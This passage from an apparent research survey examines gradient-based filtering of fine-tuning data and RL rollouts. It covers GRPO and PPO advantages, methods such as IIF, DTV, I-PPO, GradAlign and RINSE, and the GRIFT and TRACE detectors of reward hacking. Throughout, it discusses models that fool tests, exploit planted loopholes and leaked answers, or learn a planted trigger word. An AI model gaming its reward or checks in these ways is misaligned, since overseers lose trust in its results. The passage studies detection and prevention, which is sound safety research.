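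Gradient size is not a reliable warning sign in every setting. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* sorted Dolly into five groups by answer length. Training Qwen3 8B on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged 3 tokens, led to an attack success rate of only 1.8 percent. A model trained on such short answers may write too little to cause harm. The paper also tested a length-corrected score based on gradient size, which did not rank the five groups correctly in any of six settings.

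The clearest evidence that gradient direction matters comes from He et al., who rescaled every gradient to length one so that size could not directly affect their rankings. Changing only the reference, by subtracting the gradients of safe answers, lowered the attack success rate for the bottom 100 Alpaca examples from 53.1 to 3.8 percent. Size alone can't explain that drop, although the new direction could still be tracking something correlated with size, such as an answer's format.

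## Scoring rollouts during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning makes every example in the dataset more likely, but reinforcement learning makes some rollouts more likely and others less likely. A filter therefore has to account for both a rollout's content and whether training will raise or lower its probability.

### The advantage in a rollout's gradient

Let y be a rollout sampled for prompt x, A its advantage, and π(y | x) the probability the model gives it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the loss on the rollout is −A log π(y | x), and its gradient is:

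g = −A ∇ log π(y | x)

Fine-tuning the model on the same text would use the loss −log π(y | x), whose gradient is −∇ log π(y | x). A rollout's gradient in reinforcement learning is therefore its fine-tuning gradient multiplied by its advantage. A negative advantage reverses the gradient's direction, and an advantage of zero removes the rollout from the update.

The two most common algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate A. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict future reward, and gives each token an advantage based on how the outcome compares with the prediction. PPO also limits each update by dropping a token's contribution to the gradient once training has pushed its probability far enough in the direction set by its advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and calculates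 each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose GRPO samples four programs for one problem, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two of the programs are hacks that try to fool the tests, and only one of them succeeds. The reference direction comes from the fine-tuning gradients of known hacks. The dot product of a program's fine-tuning gradient with this direction is 3 for each of the two sampled hacks and 0 for each honest program.

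| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Dot product without advantage | Dot product with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful hack | 1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Failed hack | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the successful hack teaches the model to hack, while training on the failed one discourages it. With all four rollouts, the two effects cancel. A filter that ignores the advantage removes both hacks, so the total is still zero and the useful correction from the failed hack is lost. A filter that includes the advantage removes only the successful hack, which leaves a total of −3, so the update makes hacking less likely.

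*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) gives a general version of this sum. For one prompt, the GRPO gradient is proportional to:

√(J(1 − J)) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

Here J is the success rate, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the average gradients of the rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, before the advantage is applied. If hacks are equally common among rewarded and unrewarded rollouts and have similar gradients in both, their contributions cancel, so hacking spreads when it is more common among the rewarded ones. The expression is also zero when J is 1, so if every rollout in a group hacks successfully, the group produces no update and the filter has nothing to remove, even though the model has already learned the hack.

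Removing a rollout from a GRPO group can also change the advantages of the others. Without the successful hack, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and recalculating the advantages gives about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The honest program's gradient is then 41 percent larger than before. Shu and colleagues used PPO partly because its critic allows them to treat each rollout's advantage as fixed.

### Why a rollout's influence is hard to trace

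Hu and colleagues explain why standard attribution methods are poorly suited to measuring a rollout's indirect effect, which is the change it causes in the rollouts the model samples later. Retraining without each record takes too much compute, and gradients cannot pass through the random choice of the next rollout. Ignoring the effect causes errors that may compound exponentially from one round to the next. There is also no fixed validation set, because the situations worth testing depend on what the current model does.

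They therefore limit the question to one round of training. In each round, the current model fills a buffer with new records and then trains on them. The buffer stays fixed during that training, so the usual gradient estimate applies. They measure each record's effect on one of two targets:

action target = log π(a | s)

return target = average over the buffer of Â log π(a | s)

Here, s is a situation, a is an action, and Â is the estimated advantage of that action. The action target helps explain why the model came to prefer a particular action. The return target is a proxy for total reward, because it rises when actions that did better than expected become more likely.

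As in TracIn, a record's score is a sum of gradient dot products, but over only one round of training. A positive score means the record raises the target. Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) saves time by computing the score only once, with the parameters from the start of the round. It removes some or all of the records with negative return scores, trains on the rest, and uses the improved model to fill a new buffer.

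### Records that teach the wrong lesson

Hu and colleagues first tested this on small agents in six simulated environments, including grid mazes, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. In one maze, they checked the estimated advantages by simulating many continuations from the same situation and action. The lowest-scoring records often had an advantage that was far from the simulated value or had the wrong sign. In another maze, low-scoring records had a positive advantage even though the agent was moving away from the goal. The harm came from misjudging the action, an error that would not be visible from the action alone.

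IIF needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Removing a similar share of records at random made training worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using less data. The comparison somewhat favours IIF, because the researchers tried several removal rates and reported the best. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice.

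They then used IIF to make a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The filter removed about half the data in each round. With it, training overtook the standard method in less than half as many rounds and took about a quarter of the total time. The model also did better on different prompts scored by a different toxicity detector, so the improvement was not limited to scores from the classifier used in training.

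The scores became less informative as the agents learned. Hu and colleagues tracked how one driving behaviour developed. At first, the influential records were those that paired the action with a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, they came from similar situations. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and were largely noise.

### A batch as its own reference

IIF scores each record in a buffer against a target built from the same buffer. At the start of a round, the return target's gradient is the average of the records' policy gradients, so the filter checks whether each record's gradient aligns with that average.

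*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison explicitly. Its method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), removes a rollout if its gradient has a negative dot product with the batch's average gradient. A second version, DTV-Loo, leaves the rollout being scored out of the average, as LOOM does. Like LOOM, both versions rely on most of the batch being good.

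Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on grade-school maths problems. In one condition they reversed the reward ranking in a fifth of the prompt groups, so that worse answers got higher rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Correct rewards | A fifth of groups reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| Random removal, 5 percent | 52.1 | 41.0 |
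| Random removal, 10 percent | 45.1 | 51.3 |
| *GradAlign* | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| DTV | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| DTV-Loo | 54.2 | 52.3 |

Both versions of DTV did best and varied little between seeds. Random removal was erratic, with standard deviations of up to 20 points, but it beat standard GRPO in two of its four tests. Some of DTV's gain may therefore have come from something other than choosing the right rollouts.

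A rollout's own squared gradient length made up most of its DTV score, so the filter can keep an outlier because its gradient is long. This mattered more when Jia and colleagues trained another model on pairs of better and worse answers, with 40 percent of the pairs corrupted. DTV-Loo chose the better answer 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.1 percent for DTV and 43.0 percent for training without a filter.

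Hu and colleagues argue that the combined signal from advantages can remain reasonably reliable even when individual advantages are wrong. The results with reversed rewards support this when the errors affect a minority of the data.

### Comparing rollouts with human solutions

Shu and colleagues take the reference from outside the batch, in the form of human-preferred solutions. After dropping the rollouts with negative scores, their method, influence-guided PPO (I-PPO), gives each remaining rollout a weight:

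weight = score / average score of the rollouts kept

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weights average 1, so reweighting changes how much each rollout counts without making the loss larger overall.

The experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and covered maths, physics and everyday reasoning. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, of each model's most common answer to a question.

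| Model and task | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho 1B, grade-school maths | 42.5 | 44.3 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school maths | 63.6 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, olympiad physics | 14.7 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| Phi 3 4B, everyday reasoning | 68.9 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

Shu and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons. They estimated the errors from five runs of each trained model, which may leave out the variation between training runs. I-PPO also uses worked solutions during reinforcement learning, while plain PPO does not. But on Rho 1B, I-PPO did better than dropping half the rollouts at random, which suggests that the scores helped.

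GPT-4o labelled three kinds of fault in rollouts that reached the right answer through poor reasoning: incorrect steps, nonsense, and skipped steps. In one example, the task was to find the minutes of advertising in a half-hour newscast with 24 minutes of other content. The model subtracted 30 from 24 and wrote 6. Because the answer was right, a check of the answer alone would reward the rollout, but I-PPO gave it a negative score.

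On maths problems, GPT-4o found a fault in 25 to 41 percent of the correct rollouts that I-PPO dropped, depending on the model, and in 11 to 22 percent of those it kept. The score therefore carries some information about reasoning quality, but it is a poor detector of bad reasoning, because most of the correct rollouts that I-PPO dropped had no labelled fault.

Skipped steps were by far the most common fault, so it is unclear whether the filter detects bad reasoning or a terse style. Human solutions usually show their steps, so a rollout that does the same may match the reference better. In a separate analysis of the rollouts' text, Shu and colleagues linked positive scores to explicit, step-by-step arithmetic, which fits either explanation.

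With this kind of reference, the filter can also discard useful corrections, even though its score includes the advantage. A clearly written but incorrect solution shares its language and format with the human solutions, so its fine-tuning gradient may have a positive dot product with theirs, say 2. If its advantage is −1, the score is −2 and I-PPO drops the rollout, although training on it would have taught the model to avoid the mistake.

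### Choosing problems by their gradients

*GradAlign* reduces this difficulty by using reinforcement learning gradients for both the reference and the candidates. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so whatever the answers share tends to cancel. The method scores whole problems instead of single rollouts. In the standard set-up, the model tries each candidate problem 16 times, and the algorithm trains on the quarter of the problems whose average gradients have the highest cosine with the validation gradient. This adds about 65 percent to the computation.

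In the most relevant experiment, the researchers replaced the reward with a coin flip for half the training problems. They kept a small set of competition problems with reliable rewards as the reference. The table compares four ways of choosing the training problems for Qwen3 8B. All figures are percentages. LearnAlign also uses gradient similarity, but it compares the training problems with one another instead of with a trusted reference.

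| Selection method | Corrupted problems chosen at the start | Corrupted problems chosen at step 100 | Test accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8 | 29.9 | 44.4 |
| LearnAlign | 33.5 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| Success rate nearest 50 percent | 81.8 | 87.1 | 15.2 |

The trusted reference made a clear difference. By step 100, LearnAlign selected almost as many corrupted problems as random selection did. Selecting problems of medium difficulty failed badly, because a reward set by coin flip makes any problem look as if the model solves it half the time.

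Rewards assigned by coin flip are easier to filter out than reward hacks. When the reward is unrelated to the answer, the positive and negative updates cancel on average, leaving noise with no consistent direction. Reward hacks are reliably rewarded, so their updates keep pointing the same way. The experiment shows that the method can reject noise, but it is weaker evidence that the method can reject reward hacks.

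A small reference set can be enough to identify relevant problems. In one experiment, the goal was for a model to learn a number game that made up about 12 percent of the training problems. Selecting with ten validation problems gave a test accuracy of 32.7 percent, compared with 34.0 percent with a hundred and 10.4 percent with random selection. In Jia and colleagues' tests, however, GradAlign improved on standard GRPO by only about half a point, with or without reversed rewards.

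### Effects beyond the next update

A filter that scores records over a single round can undervalue those whose benefit comes later. In *RL-IF*'s lunar lander simulation, some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful over one round but helped over several. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

To look further ahead, the method tracks how removing one record would change the parameters. Let Δ be that change, η the learning rate and H the average Hessian of a later batch. After one more training step, the change becomes:

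Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ + sampling term

The identity matrix I leaves Δ unchanged, and ηH accounts for the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5 in some direction, each step halves the change in that direction, so only about 3 percent is left after five steps, while a change in a flat direction remains in full. Two records that have the same score now can therefore differ greatly in their lasting effects. The sampling term accounts for the changed model's rollouts, which would be different.

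The researchers checked the estimates by removing groups of records, retraining, and measuring how well the scores predicted the results. For a simulated four-legged robot, the rank correlation was 0.055 for TracIn and 0.19 for RL-IF, whether or not RL-IF included the sampling term. RL-IF predicted the results better, but still weakly. The sampling term seemed to help in a small maze, where it raised the correlation for single records from 0.46 to 0.69, compared with 0.54 for TracIn. These differences are uncertain because the results varied widely between seeds.

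The RINSE filter first trains normally for up to five rounds. It then scores all the records using the resulting model, returns to the model saved before those rounds, and trains again without the worst records. Across six simulated environments, RINSE needed an average of 42.8 percent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance.

On the detoxification task, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. The comparison is not entirely fair to IIF, because both filters discarded 10 percent of the data, while Hu and colleagues had removed about half. The researchers measured toxicity with a separate classifier to guard against reward hacking, but that classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, and GPT-Neo writes mainly in English.

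*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, takes a similar approach. It scores earlier records by their effect on a target built from a better model's later rollouts. Its estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining, but the retraining reused the saved rollouts, so this check did not measure the effect on later data.

Looking ahead could help a safety filter catch a rollout whose harm appears only after several updates. But it involves training a copy of the model on harmful rollouts before the filter identifies them, so developers would have to discard that copy.

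### A reference independent of the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the developer wants, from the proxy reward, which the training algorithm uses. If the reference direction also comes from the proxy reward, the gradient of a successful hack aligns with it and the rollout passes the filter.

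Suppose a toy model has two parameters, one for solving problems and one for fooling the tests. Eight rollouts earn a high reward, and the rest of the batch has no effect. Six of the eight are hacks that would each change the parameters by (0, 1). The two honest rollouts would each change them by (1, −0.5). The average change over the eight is (0.25, 0.625).

| Rollout | Dot product with the batch average | Dot product with human solutions (1, −0.5) |
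|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.625 | −0.5 |
| Honest solution | −0.0625 | 1.25 |

A filter that uses the batch average as its reference keeps all six hacks and removes both honest solutions. Using the human solutions as the reference reverses these decisions. Averaging over a batch reduces random errors in the reward, but not a systematic error like this one.

Looking several rounds ahead doesn't solve this problem. RINSE takes its reference from the end of the window, when a model that has discovered a hack probably uses it more often. The algorithm shortens the window if the average reward falls, but successful hacking makes the reward rise.

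Published tests rarely combine an independent reference with a reward that the model can exploit. The table also includes a method that changes the whole update instead of filtering rollouts. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method against a planted loophole.

| Method | Source of the reference | Independent of the training reward? | Flaw planted in the reward |
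|---|---|---|---|
| IIF and RINSE | The model's own rewarded rollouts | No | None |
| DTV | The current batch | No | Reversed rankings |
| GradAlign | Validation problems with sound rewards | Yes, of the planted flaw | Coin flips |
| I-PPO | Human-preferred solutions | Yes | None |
| Deng and colleagues | A few clean supervised training steps | Yes | An exploitable loophole |

Deng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 3B briefly on clean data and found the main directions in which each layer's weights changed. They then ran reinforcement learning on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

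Under standard training, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Keeping ten clean directions gave a true reward of 0.532 after one pass and 0.510 after two. Keeping one direction delayed hacking the longest, and the proxy reward showed no sign of levelling off near its maximum within 400 steps. The paper describes the model with five or ten directions as free of hacking only up to step 200. If the stated batch size counts rollouts, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the true reward figures may stop just before hacking would appear.

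This is the most direct evidence that an independent reference can slow reward hacking, but it doesn't test a rollout filter, because the projection mixes all the rollouts in a batch and cannot remove an individual bad one. The projection also ignores sign, so it allows steps backwards along a clean direction as well as forwards. The researchers didn't compare the clean directions with the same number of random ones, so it is unclear whether restricting the update was enough by itself. Wang and colleagues' gradient-based hack detector is closer to a rollout filter, though Nautiyal questions what such scores measure.

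New validation problems can provide a sound, independent reference if the loophole is in the training prompts, but not if it is in a grader that scores both sets. In the GradAlign experiments, one language model graded all answers except those with coin-flip rewards, so a phrase that caused it to accept wrong answers would earn rewards on the validation problems too.

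## Detecting reward hacking from gradients, and what else the score may measure

Most gradient filters for reinforcement learning select good rollouts, so they provide little evidence about whether hacks share a gradient direction. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested this more directly with a detector called gradient fingerprint (GRIFT), which found hacks more reliably than two methods that rely on the model's written reasoning. But Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for data attribution in reinforcement learning, shows that a gradient score can look accurate while measuring something else, such as the size of the gradient.

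### How GRIFT scores a response

GRIFT starts with prompts and responses sampled from one saved copy of the model. It then takes five steps.

1. It selects five layers. For each layer, it compares the activations going in with those coming out, and it picks the layers where they differ most.
2. It attaches LoRA adapters to these layers and computes the gradient of −log p(response | prompt) with respect to the adapters' parameters only.
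3. It multiplies this gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, then rescales the result to length one. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest mean.
5. An expert reads the 16 responses closest to each cluster's mean and labels them as hacks, honest solutions or unclear. The cluster with the larger share of honest solutions becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster.

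In the experiments, the expert was a language model, GPT-5.3, which did not know what the loophole was.

Let d_hack and d_honest be the squared distances from a response's fingerprint to the means of the two clusters. The score is:

score = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the response is more likely to be a hack. Suppose each fingerprint has only two numbers, the honest mean is (0.8, 0) and the hacking mean is (0, 0.8). A response with fingerprint (0.6, 0.8) has d_honest = 0.68 and d_hack = 0.36. Its score is about 0.58, so it counts as a probable hack.

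Although GRIFT uses distances, it is a gradient-similarity filter in disguise. Let f be the fingerprint and μ_hack and μ_honest the two means. Because f has length one, expanding the squares gives:

d_honest − d_hack = 2 f · (μ_hack − μ_honest) + constant

The score rises with this difference, so it ranks responses by their dot product with μ_hack − μ_honest. This vector is the mean gradient of bad examples minus the mean gradient of good ones, the same kind of reference direction that He and colleagues used for fine-tuning data. GRIFT differs mainly in finding the two groups by clustering instead of starting from a reference set.

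GRIFT doesn't use the advantage, so in ordinary reinforcement learning it would flag failed hacks as well as successful ones. This mattered little in the training experiments, because Wang, Pham and colleagues discarded every response with a wrong final answer before applying the filter.

### Why someone has to label the clusters

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason for using this reference direction. They study reinforcement learning with an automatic check that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p_H be the probability that the model produces a hack and p_G the probability that it produces a correct response. Let s_H and s_G be the gradients of log p_H and log p_G, and let g_R be the gradient of the average reward, which training follows. Then:

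rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = (s_H − s_G) · g_R

Hacks therefore become more likely relative to correct responses whenever the update aligns with the difference between the two groups' average gradients. Apart from its sign, GRIFT's reference direction is a rough estimate of this difference, computed from five layers with every gradient rescaled.

The paper also proves that no method can find this direction from the training record alone. The proof compares two worlds with the same model and the same automatic check. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other, half of them are hacks. The check gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same responses and gradients. A detector that uses only this record will flag hacking equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

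Clustering may separate the responses into two groups, but it can't identify which group contains the hacks. The 32 labelled responses provide that information, and if the expert gets the comparison backwards, the filter will keep the hacks and remove the honest solutions.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every definition of correctness. A detector can still work without labels if it relies on a sound assumption about how hacks differ from honest work.

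### The main competitor

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer each time, and records the average reward. A model that needs its reasoning gets little reward until the cutoff is near the end, while one that copies a planted answer can get the reward almost immediately, however long its written reasoning is.

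The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. (This differs from the AUC that measures how well a filter sorts examples.) A response counts as a hack if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared GRIFT with TRACE and with a reasoning monitor on three tasks:

- BigMath, the mathematics problems with the answer disguised as a problem ID.
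- APPS, a set of programming problems with a solution in the prompt.
- AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. There is no planted hint, but a model can guess the right option and justify it with bad reasoning.

For the first two tasks, the researchers used what they call a counterfactual test, replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. They labelled a response honest if the model still solved the problem and a hack if it failed. This test doesn't work for AR-LSAT, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

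### How well GRIFT found the hacks

The table gives approximate F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of target examples that the detector finds.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Code | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| BigMath, up to step 15 | 67–77 | at most 53 | at most 43 |

GRIFT was clearly ahead on all three. It also did better than the same clustering method applied to the model's activations (61 to 66 percent on BigMath over the same steps) and to text embeddings (50 to 58 percent). So the gradients seem to contain some information that the text and the activations don't.

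However, the comparison favours GRIFT. GRIFT had 32 labelled examples, while TRACE and the monitor had none. The monitor was also Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters for code and 72 billion for the other tasks, which is a weaker model than GRIFT's expert, GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 used the monitor's prompt and read only text, yet on code it labelled 94 to 100 percent of the inspected responses in one cluster as honest and at most 16 percent in the other. A monitor based on GPT-5.3 might therefore have caught many of the hacks that the smaller model missed. On BigMath the labels separated the clusters less clearly, so reading gradients may offer more of a real advantage there.

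AR-LSAT is an unfavourable test for TRACE because its questions are multiple-choice. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that models rely less on their reasoning when they can choose from a list of answers, so an early correct answer is weaker evidence of cheating. In their own tests on mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 100 percent, but the models had already learned to hack. GRIFT's lead on BigMath comes from the first few steps, when hacking is still spreading and a filter would be most useful.

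F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks are. On code, 81 percent of responses were hacks by step 300, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 90 percent for finding hacks, higher than GRIFT's 80. Wang, Pham and colleagues don't specify whether their F1 treats hacks as the target or averages over both classes. GRIFT's lead over the other methods is therefore more informative than its absolute score.

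Its performance fell sharply once more than 90 percent of the responses were hacks. On BigMath, F1 dropped to 16 percent at step 20, when 92 percent of the responses were hacks. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it probably split the hacks into two groups. A related failure occurred on AR-LSAT, where a third group of responses had appeared by step 25 and clustering into two groups could no longer separate them properly.

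Even when clustering worked, the honest cluster contained many hacks, so belonging to it was weak evidence that a response was honest. On code, only 55 to 59 percent of its responses passed the counterfactual test, compared with 9 to 10 percent in the hacking cluster. GPT-5.3 had approved nearly all the responses it inspected from the honest cluster, but it saw only those closest to the mean, which may partly explain why its approval rate was higher than the pass rate.

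### Training on the responses that pass

To test GRIFT as a filter, Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, after 10 steps on BigMath and 20 on code. They then fine-tuned the model on the new responses that GRIFT kept. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, which for BigMath and code is the share of test problems the model solved according to the counterfactual test.

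| Training | BigMath | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with a loophole, continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on random correct responses | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on responses kept by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses kept by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

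Filtering with GRIFT gave the best result on every task, but it recovered only part of the performance lost to the loophole. On BigMath, 88 percent of the responses it kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71 percent for TRACE.

Chance could explain GRIFT's lead over TRACE on BigMath and AR-LSAT, which is about nine of 440 test problems on BigMath and about seven of 230 questions on AR-LSAT. The lead on code is more convincing, at about 21 of 271 problems. Code is also the only task on which training on random correct responses made the model worse, presumably because so many of those responses were hacks.

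The researchers also measured accuracy with the leaked answers still in the prompt. A model that scores much higher with the leak than without it is probably still relying on it. On code, this gap was 29.9 points before fine-tuning, 51.8 after filtering with TRACE and 9.5 after filtering with GRIFT. GRIFT reduced reliance on the leak much less on mathematics, where the BigMath gap fell only from 11.5 to 8.6 points.

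### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal instead trained a model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so that the cause of the behaviour was known, and checked whether gradient scores could identify it. He first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the association with ten examples, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

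These rollouts seem to have caused the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed them and retrained the model. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the seed. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

He then ranked the rollouts by several gradient methods, took as many from the top as had received the bonus, and counted how many were correct. The table gives the precision for three training runs that differed only in random seed.

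| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about "QZXBT", worked just as well as the first three methods, whose precision was more than four times chance. It was slightly better than all three on two of the seeds.

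### Why size predicted the answer

The way GRPO calculates advantages explains this. A group of four rollouts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the gradient. If one of them receives a bonus of 8 and the others get 0, the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the group now contributes to the gradient. The planted bonus created this variation in rewards, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients, whatever behaviour the bonus rewarded.

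Real reward hacks could have the same effect when they first appear, because a few successful hacks among many failures also create variation. But so does any problem the model solves only some of the time. A filter that responds to gradient size would then remove the rollouts the model could learn most from, including honest ones. Bach and colleagues similarly found that, in fine-tuning, filtering by gradient size alone made models safer even though most of the removed examples were harmless.

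The size of the gradient can also be informative. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a run in which a small model learned mathematics with a language model as the grader. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed and the model began to exploit the grader. The paper attributes this to hacks often sitting on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Growing gradients may therefore be a useful sign of reward hacking in a training run, even if they can't identify the rollouts responsible.

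These rankings were also limited because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient per training step, which gave all 16 rollouts in a step the same score. Within the first 200 steps, where rollouts with and without the bonus were mixed, every method was close to chance. The scores identified the steps in which the model was learning but could not separate the rollouts within a step. A filter that computes a gradient for every rollout avoids this problem.

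### Fluent responses look like the planted behaviour

Nautiyal therefore sampled new rollouts from the model saved at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. He measured each method's AUC within the group of rollouts for each prompt, which is how often the method ranked a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it.

The comparison included a fluency baseline, the average log-probability that the model gave to a response's tokens. This baseline did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same rollouts. For seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724 and gradient size 0.721, while two versions of gradient similarity had 0.669 and 0.652. For the other seeds, fluency reached about 0.8.

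By step 100, between 82 and 93 percent of the responses contained "QZXBT", and the model gave lower probabilities to responses without it. Sorting responses by probability therefore nearly sorts them by behaviour. Gradients depend on the model's prediction errors, so a gradient score can reflect the same difference without detecting anything specific to "QZXBT". The effect was weakest for seed 2, where the behaviour was least common, as expected under this explanation.

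This would be a serious fault in a filter, because an original honest solution can be as improbable as an unfamiliar hack, and a score that tracks fluency would be similar for both. The score's meaning could also reverse during training, since a hack that is unusual when it first appears becomes ordinary once the model has learned it.

### Different runs, different answers

To remove the effect of fluency, Nautiyal built the reference from minimal pairs of sentences, differing only in whether they contained "QZXBT" or a neutral word. He also used regression to subtract the part of each score that fluency could predict. The table gives the remaining AUC for five sets of rollouts, where "direction" means cosine similarity to the reference.

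| Rollouts | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0, first set | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Seed 0, second set | 0.446 | 0.667 |
| Seed 1, first set | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Seed 1, second set | 0.526 | 0.581 |
| Seed 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Gradient direction worked modestly for seed 2 and for one set from seed 1, and was close to chance otherwise. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had decided that direction would count as a success only if it convincingly beat both chance and gradient size. It didn't for any of the three seeds.

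The two results for seed 1 came from the same model. The first set of responses had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, which would normally count as evidence of a real effect. The second set gave 0.526, and its interval included 0.5. The intervals were misleading because they reflected only the variation between responses within one set, and not the variation between sets or between training runs. The runs differed a lot despite identical settings, and their final models produced "QZXBT" for 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts.

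Most evaluations of data attribution in reinforcement learning report a single run, so a result of 0.62 could mean that the method works or could be due to chance variation between runs.

### The direction survives in single tokens

One gradient result held for all three seeds. Nautiyal isolated the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens and compared it with two references. The in-context reference came from places where the model had written "QZXBT" in its responses, and the constructed reference put the word at the start of a reply. The table gives the cosine similarities.

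| Reference | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Constructed | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The same word had a useful gradient in one position and a useless or misleading one in another.

The contrast with the weak results for whole responses makes sense, because the signal from a few tokens can easily be diluted by hundreds of others. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with orthogonal gradients of equal length. If one token's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the reference and the others have a cosine of 0, the cosine for the whole response is 0.2/√100 = 0.02.

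Scoring tokens or short passages might therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts. The evidence is limited, though, because the planted behaviour is a single made-up word, and a dishonest argument spread over a page has no such marker. The model also uses the same parameters to read and write this word, which may by itself produce some of the similarity.

### Does GRIFT pass the same checks?

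Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist for anyone testing attribution in reinforcement learning. GRIFT meets some of its requirements.

| Requirement | GRIFT |
|---|---|
| Beat a ranking by gradient size alone | Partly: it removes size from the score, but has no size-only comparison |
| Confirm that the scores could separate the examples | Yes: every response has its own gradient |
| Cover the parameters behind the behaviour | Partly: it uses adapters in five layers |
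| Build the reference where the behaviour occurs | Yes: it uses the model's own responses |
| Beat a fluency baseline | No |
| Repeat the test with several seeds and sets of responses | Partly: it covers several checkpoints and four clustering seeds, but no repeated training runs |

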